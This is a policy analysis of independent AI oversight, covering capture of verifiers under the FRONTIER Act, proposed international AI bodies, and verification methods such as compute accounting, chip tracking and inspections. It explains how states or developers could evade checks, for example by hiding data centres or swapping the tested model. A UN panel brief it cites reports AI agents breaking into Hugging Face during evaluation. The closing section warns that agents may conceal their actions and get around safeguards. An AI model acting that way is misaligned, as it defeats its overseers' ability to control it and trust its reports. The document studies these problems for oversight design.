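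Evidence from another field suggests this is a serious danger. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they inspected polluted less.

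Congress could copy this arrangement by having the under secretary assign verifiers at random and pay them from a fee on all large developers, but this would give the government more control over verifiers' work and income. An independent board or an office of Congress could manage the money instead. Verifiers' work would also be harder to check than in India, because a second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney more easily than the danger of an AI model.

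The bill would protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the bill also protects careless verifiers, who would risk little beyond their licence. Capping damages instead, and making insurance compulsory, would give verifiers some financial reason to be careful.

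Developers can also influence a regulator before it inspects anything. In 2024, Wei and colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies shape regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy, and nine control of information. The interviews record what experts believed, not how often regulatory capture occurred, and they predate most of the laws and bills discussed here. They still suggest that banning officials from taking industry jobs would not be enough, because companies can also influence which risks officials study and what they know about them.

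Once an assessment begins, the developer still controls much of the information. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test advanced models before release under voluntary arrangements with the developers. No law or guideline in the survey requires these outside tests. A developer that can refuse access has strong leverage over what an evaluator may see and publish. Readers cannot check a report's conclusions if the best evidence is missing.

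The FRONTIER Act would improve on such voluntary arrangements in some ways. The government could read a verifier's full report, and the developer would have to describe and justify anything it removed from the public version. A state attorney general who received the report could ask the under secretary to review the cuts. The public might still learn little, because the bill allows redactions to protect trade secrets. Adding a second verifier, chosen by someone other than the developer, would help. That verifier could read the full evidence and publish a short statement on whether it supported the conclusions.

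Fines may not deter the richest companies either. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years averages about $9 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day would be painful, but the developer might accept it for a few weeks to release a valuable model on time. The power to suspend a model is a stronger deterrent, but the bill gives that power to the commerce secretary, who may have political reasons not to use it.

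### Does independence make oversight slow or undemocratic?

An AI model can become dangerous within days, for instance if someone finds a way to disable its safeguards. Critics of independent regulators argue that a minister can respond immediately, while a regulator with its own board, procedures and appeals may take months. Ireland's data protection authority has a reputation for slowness, despite its strong legal independence.

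Independent oversight need not be slow, because a law can set short deadlines without letting a minister control the findings. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would give a verifier seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and 72 hours to refer an imminent danger. Political control can itself be disorderly, as the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models showed.

The democratic objection is harder to answer, because voters cannot remove the head of an independent regulator and independence can protect people who abuse their power. Thailand's election commission was well protected from elected politicians, and it helped unelected elites defeat them. An AI regulator with secret evidence and the power to shut down a major product would also need strong outside checks. In the German case, the EU court answered that parliament can choose a regulator's leaders and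 hear its reports, and that courts can overturn its decisions. These checks work less well when much of the evidence is classified, unless some legislators and judges have clearance to read it.

How much democratic control a body needs depends on what it decides. A minister's preferences should not affect a finding on whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because that is a question of fact. Whether to release such a model anyway is partly a question of values, because people disagree about how much risk its benefits justify.

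The FRONTIER Act blurs the distinction between estimating risk and deciding how much risk is acceptable. It defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk, and asks the verifier to judge whether a developer has achieved this. A private company, paid by the developer and largely immune from lawsuits, would therefore help decide how many possible deaths a product's benefits could justify. Congress could instead set the acceptable level of risk itself, and ask verifiers only to estimate a model's risk and publish their reasoning. An official who wanted to allow a model above that level would then have to sign a public decision, which voters could hold against the government that appointed the official.

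## Proposed international AI bodies and verification regimes

A national regulator can usually inspect only the developers in its own country, but a government that restrains those developers will want evidence that rival countries are restraining theirs. Researchers and officials have proposed several international bodies that could help, and two already exist in a modest form.

### Who would control the proposed bodies

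The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the secretary-general recommends the members and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. The panel summarises existing research in an annual report and can publish shorter briefs in between. It has no right to test a model or enter a data centre, and its mandate excludes military AI.

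The best protection for the UN's AI panel is that no government has to approve its reports, whereas governments do approve the main summaries of the UN's climate science panel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, says those countries wanted governments to have some say in how the AI panel works, while richer countries firmly opposed this. Nearly everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large American ones.

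The United States objected to the UN scientific panel on AI. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, quotes an American representative as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence. But no country has a veto in the General Assembly, which appointed the panel's members in February 2026. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

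In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. In it, the panel warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel can evidently criticise a powerful American company by name, but it has not yet shown that it would do the same to a government. It can also only assess evidence that others have made available.

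The panel has little financial security because it relies on the UN's existing resources and on voluntary donations, which companies may make if the donations are public. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during the session that starts in September 2027. According to Minkara, the members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could change or end the panel before its first members finish their terms.

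Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of AI testing institutes in November 2024, without China. Each government funds its own institute and can silence it, but not the others. However, the network has no inspectors of its own, and an American order like the one to Anthropic in June 2026 could cut off every foreign member at once.

OpenAI's leaders and the UN secretary-general raised the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. People use the phrase for quite different proposals. A close copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency would have a board of governments that chose its head, and its members would pay dues. Host countries would admit inspectors under an agreement, and the agency would share most findings about a country confidentially with member states. Its task would be harder than the IAEA's because it would have to inspect the countries with the most powerful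 AI, while the IAEA mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large-scale AI training and research that could lead to AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would fund and supervise a technical body.

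The council would appoint the technical body's director to a four-year term and could recall the director at any time. Because both countries must agree on such decisions, neither could dismiss the director alone. But either could block a second term, which would give a director who wanted one a reason to please both.

The veto over inspections is a bigger weakness. The council would have to unanimously approve each "challenge inspection", a visit to a site where someone suspects a violation. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

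Scher and colleagues argue that the council should reflect who has power over AI, and they expect each country's intelligence services to watch the other country. The two governments would probably not sign without this control over the council. But every other country would then depend on two governments that might both prefer not to disclose a violation.

| Body | Who appoints its leaders | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish |
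|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly appoints the members, who elect the chairs | UN and voluntary donors | Nobody, as it has no inspection role | The panel |
| Network of testing institutes | Each government | Each government | Developers | Each institute, if its government allows |
| "IAEA for AI" on the nuclear model | A board of governments | Member states | The host country | Mostly member states |
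| Draft superintelligence agreement | The United States and China together | The United States and China | The host country, after both council members approve a challenge inspection | The director, subject to either council member's veto |

### What a verification regime would check

Training an advanced model takes an enormous number of calculations, often run on thousands of specialised chips for months. Researchers count these calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Models trained with more FLOP are usually more capable, so limiting FLOP roughly limits capability. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

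These limits would need regular updating, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could, two years later, produce a model that would originally have needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These efficiency gains are the main reason the draft also restricts research.

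*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking a country's declared AI activity and looking for undeclared activity. For declared activity, inspectors need to confirm that a developer trained a model as it says and that the model has the properties it claims. For undeclared activity, they need to rule out unexplained computing time at declared data centres and the existence of hidden ones.

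The check for unexplained computing time resembles the nuclear inspectors' subtraction. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a yardstick. In 30 days these chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 28 hours for the whole data centre. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the month's computing time. If they could not explain 200,000 chip-hours, the data centre could not have broken the limit alone, but could have done so with another.

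*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check an operator's claims about how its chips were used. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently join others in training a large model.

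Inspectors could keep track of the chips by counting them and installing cameras, or each chip could prove its rough location by replying to trusted servers around the world. A signal travels about 200 km per millisecond through fibre-optic cable, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 km of the server. The weakness of this method is that anyone who extracted a chip's secret identifying key could make another device answer from somewhere else.

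Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread training across many sites. The draft agreement exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s because one such cluster would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If someone could link 100 of these clusters efficiently, together they would take only about a week.

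Once a model is in use, inspectors must confirm that it is the one they tested. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing and release another. Secure areas inside some chips could help by confirming which model is running and letting testers examine it without copying it. But even a genuine result is of little use if the test is poor, and the science of testing models is still immature.

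### Whose consent each method needs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper calls the layers largely independent because each could in principle detect violations without the others.

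The verification methods are less independent of one another politically. A government that expels foreign inspectors can end the interviews, remove the power meters and disconnect the traffic monitors on the same day, so it also helps to sort the methods by whose consent they need.

| Consent needed from | Methods |
|---|---|
| Host government | Site visits, cameras, traffic monitors, power meters, staff interviews, national chip registers |
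| Developer | Training records, tests of unreleased models, repeats of declared work |
| Nobody | Satellites and other intelligence, chip sales records held abroad, tests of models anyone can download, whistleblowers who contact a foreign body |

A developer's cooperation is hard to separate from its government's. A law can force a developer to cooperate, but the host government must enforce it. A government may also bar foreign testers whom the developer welcomes.

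Security features in chips fall somewhere in between. A buyer would accept monitoring once, at purchase, and the chip would keep reporting afterwards. The owner could still disconnect it, but other countries would notice that the reports had stopped.

Verification methods that don't need a country's consent reveal less than those that do. A satellite can show a large building and the heat it gives off, but not what its chips are calculating. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

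Sales records are useful because few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. They will become less useful as China builds its own supply chain, because foreign records will not show how many chips China makes for itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees "a paucity of orders" from China for the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy.

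### When the national regulator is captured

Verification usually starts with a declaration. Under the draft agreement, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s and would then update the register at least every 90 days. A national regulator would probably compile it.

Suppose the invented Model Inspection Office registers ten data centres but, under pressure from a minister, leaves out an eleventh, a defence ministry site with 10,000 chips. International inspectors could check every chip in the other ten and correctly report that the numbers matched the register, while the ministry could complete a prohibited training run at the eleventh in just over a day. Iraq deceived nuclear inspectors in much the same way before 1991.

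Even if ministers wanted the register to be accurate, a regulator captured by industry could accept a developer's false figures without checking them and pass them on to the international body. An independent regulator can protect its government from being accused of cheating by finding violations that ministers did not know about.

A regulator's independence could also reduce the number of foreign inspections. Other countries might accept more of its figures if they had seen it fine its own defence ministry, but they would have good reason to ask for more inspections if a minister could dismiss its director at will.

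This benefit is limited between rival states. The United States would be unlikely to trust what a Chinese regulator said about a military data centre, however well Chinese law protected the regulator, and China would be just as suspicious of an American regulator.

### Rivals that check each other

The United States and the Soviet Union checked their nuclear arms treaties by sending their own inspectors to each other's sites, rather than relying on a neutral inspectorate. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 let them watch the gates of certain former missile factories around the clock, weigh departing vehicles and in some cases X-ray them. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the two sides shared almost all the data from missile test flights.

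Neither government had to trust the other's regulator or an international official. If this approach worked for AI, the independence of national regulators would matter much less. The draft agreement borrows from this approach by posting American and Chinese inspectors at training sites and requiring written approval from both before any run above 10²² FLOP.

But AI is harder to check this way. The missiles belonged to governments and were large enough for inspectors to recognise from outside a truck, whereas most AI chips belong to private companies and look the same whatever they are calculating. Inspectors would need much closer access to commercial secrets. China might suspect American inspectors of passing those secrets to American developers, and the United States might suspect Chinese inspectors of doing the same for Chinese developers.

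The INF Treaty had no neutral inspectorate that could tell other countries who was right when the United States and Russia disagreed. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as planned. The United States later accused Russia, based on its own intelligence, of building a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

Inspectors from rival states also report to their own governments, not to the public. If the American and Chinese governments both wanted to exceed a training limit, they could agree to ignore each other's violations. Mutual inspection might be enough to sustain a deal between the two, but everyone else would have reason to want an independent body as well.

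### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, although the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next talks were due by November.

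The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other without its own government's knowledge. But the government receiving the explanation would still need another way to check it.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement would be very hard to verify, because counting chips cannot show whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it.

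Limits on chips or training runs would be easier to check, but both countries would give up more by accepting them. Bessent said after the trip that American developers needed to keep their technological lead. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How refusals change the chance of detection

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why it matters whose consent a verification method needs. Suppose a country secretly carries out a prohibited training run, and foreign inspectors, power meters and staff interviews each have an independent 50% chance of revealing it. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one reveals the run is 87.5%.

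All three channels need the host government's consent. If it refuses 40% of the time, and a refusal stops all three, the chance of detection falls to 0.6 × 87.5%, or 52.5%. Satellite surveillance needs no consent. If it replaces the interviews and is just as likely to succeed, the chance of detection is still 87.5% when the government cooperates and is 50% when it refuses. The overall chance is then (0.6 × 87.5%) + (0.4 × 50%), or 72.5%.

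| Channels | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Three, with consent always given | 87.5% |
| Three that need consent, refused 40% of the time | 52.5% |
| Four that need consent, refused 40% of the time | 56.25% |
| Two that need consent and one that does not | 72.5% |

Adding a fourth channel that needs the same consent helps very little. A regime could never catch more than 60% of violations, however many such channels it had.

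Violators probably refuse more often than honest countries do. If they refused 80% of the time, the three channels that need consent would catch only 17.5% of violations, while the mixture would catch 57.5%. A captured regulator can do similar damage without any refusal. If it left the site off the register and inspectors visited only registered sites, only satellites could detect the violation, with a 50% chance of doing so.

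The calculation is too optimistic in assuming that channels fail independently. A government that hides a data centre from inspectors will also try to hide it from satellites, perhaps by building it underground. Satellites may also be much less likely than an inspector to reveal a violation. If their chance were only 10%, the mixture would catch about 50.5% of violations, slightly fewer than the three channels that need consent. Adding satellites would be better than replacing an inspector with them.

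### Design rules and their drawbacks

A verification regime should use several bodies that report to different authorities. A national regulator, foreign inspectors, a rival state's intelligence service and a private testing group are unlikely to all give in to the same minister. But using several bodies also means that more people will see sensitive information, and any of them could leak or steal it. The regime can reduce this risk by giving each group only the evidence it needs. For example, inspectors who count chips do not need to see the model.

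The inspection body should also publish its findings on fixed dates, so that outsiders notice if a report is late. Governments may object that a report could reveal military secrets or show violators which evasion methods work. A short public version could avoid most of these problems by stating only how many inspections the body requested, how many took place and whether the declarations matched what inspectors found. The details would go in a confidential annex. No council member should be able to delay the public version.

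Refusing access should automatically raise an alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. In the first example, with three channels and refusals 40% of the time, 92.5% of violations would then be detected or raise an alarm.

Honest countries also refuse inspections, for instance to protect military secrets. Suppose that 10 of 100 sites are breaking the rules and refuse 40% of requests, while the other 90 refuse 10%. If inspectors ask to visit every site once, they can expect 4 refusals from violators and 9 from honest sites. Since most refusals would come from honest sites, a refusal should lead to another form of inspection before it leads to sanctions. The draft agreement requires a country to switch off chips if inspectors cannot verify their use, which is a useful intermediate step, although somebody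 still has to confirm that the chips are off.

Members should commit funding to the body for many years at a time, so that none can threaten to withhold it whenever a budget is due. Legislatures dislike committing money so far ahead, and guaranteed income can protect a wasteful organisation, though independent audits would help with the waste. A country may still break its promise to pay. If the United States and China shared the draft agreement's costs equally, the technical body would need a reserve of half its annual budget to operate for a year without one country's contribution.

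No single country should have a veto over inspections or publication. The most powerful countries may refuse to join on those terms, and an agreement without the United States or China would achieve little. One compromise would let them veto new obligations but not the enforcement of existing ones. For example, they could block a stricter limit on training but would need a large majority to stop an inspection under the current limit. A country could still refuse to admit inspectors, but it would have to do so openly.

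Finally, the regime should protect whistleblowers. The draft agreement would forbid retaliation, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Protection could matter a great deal because large projects need many people. If each employee independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, a project with 200 employees would have an 87% chance of exposure that year, compared with 18% for a project with 20.

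A government may regard such a programme as a way to recruit spies, especially if it pays for information. Some reports will also be false or malicious, so inspectors should look for other evidence before they accuse anyone. Asylum does little for engineers who cannot leave the country, and a government can still choose loyal staff or threaten the relatives of those who do leave.

### What technology can replace

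Technical tools could do much of the routine inspection work. Cameras and chips that report their location could replace many visits to count hardware. Foreign inspectors could use traffic monitors to check a developer's records without seeing the model. This would make inspections easier for countries to accept, because the tools could reveal little beyond whether a limit was broken.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. They estimated that one promising design, a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip, might take less than two years to develop and could be added to existing chips. Until such tools work, countries can often use more physical access instead, but that again depends on the consent of the government being inspected.

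Both sides need to trust the people who design the monitors, check them for flaws hidden by the manufacturer and repair them. If the host country does all this alone, its rivals have little reason to believe the readings, but if the rivals do it alone, the host may fear spying or sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore recommends devices that both sides have examined.

Some chips could also let an outside body switch them off remotely. This would make an agreement easier to enforce, but a captured body could use it to shut down a political opponent's computers or a rival country's hospitals. Requiring several parties to approve each shutdown would reduce the danger, but any of them could then protect a violator by refusing.

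Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could one day carry out some inspections. It could read a developer's code, report only whether the developer complied, and then delete what it had seen. But the UN panel warned in its September brief that AI agents may conceal their actions and get around safeguards they understand. Until researchers can reliably detect such behaviour, human experts will have to check the AI inspector too.

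People must also search for undeclared data centres, judge whether an unexplained gap is a mistake or a violation, and decide whether to accuse a powerful country. Even when the evidence comes from a power meter, the official who has to report an unwelcome reading can be dismissed for it.
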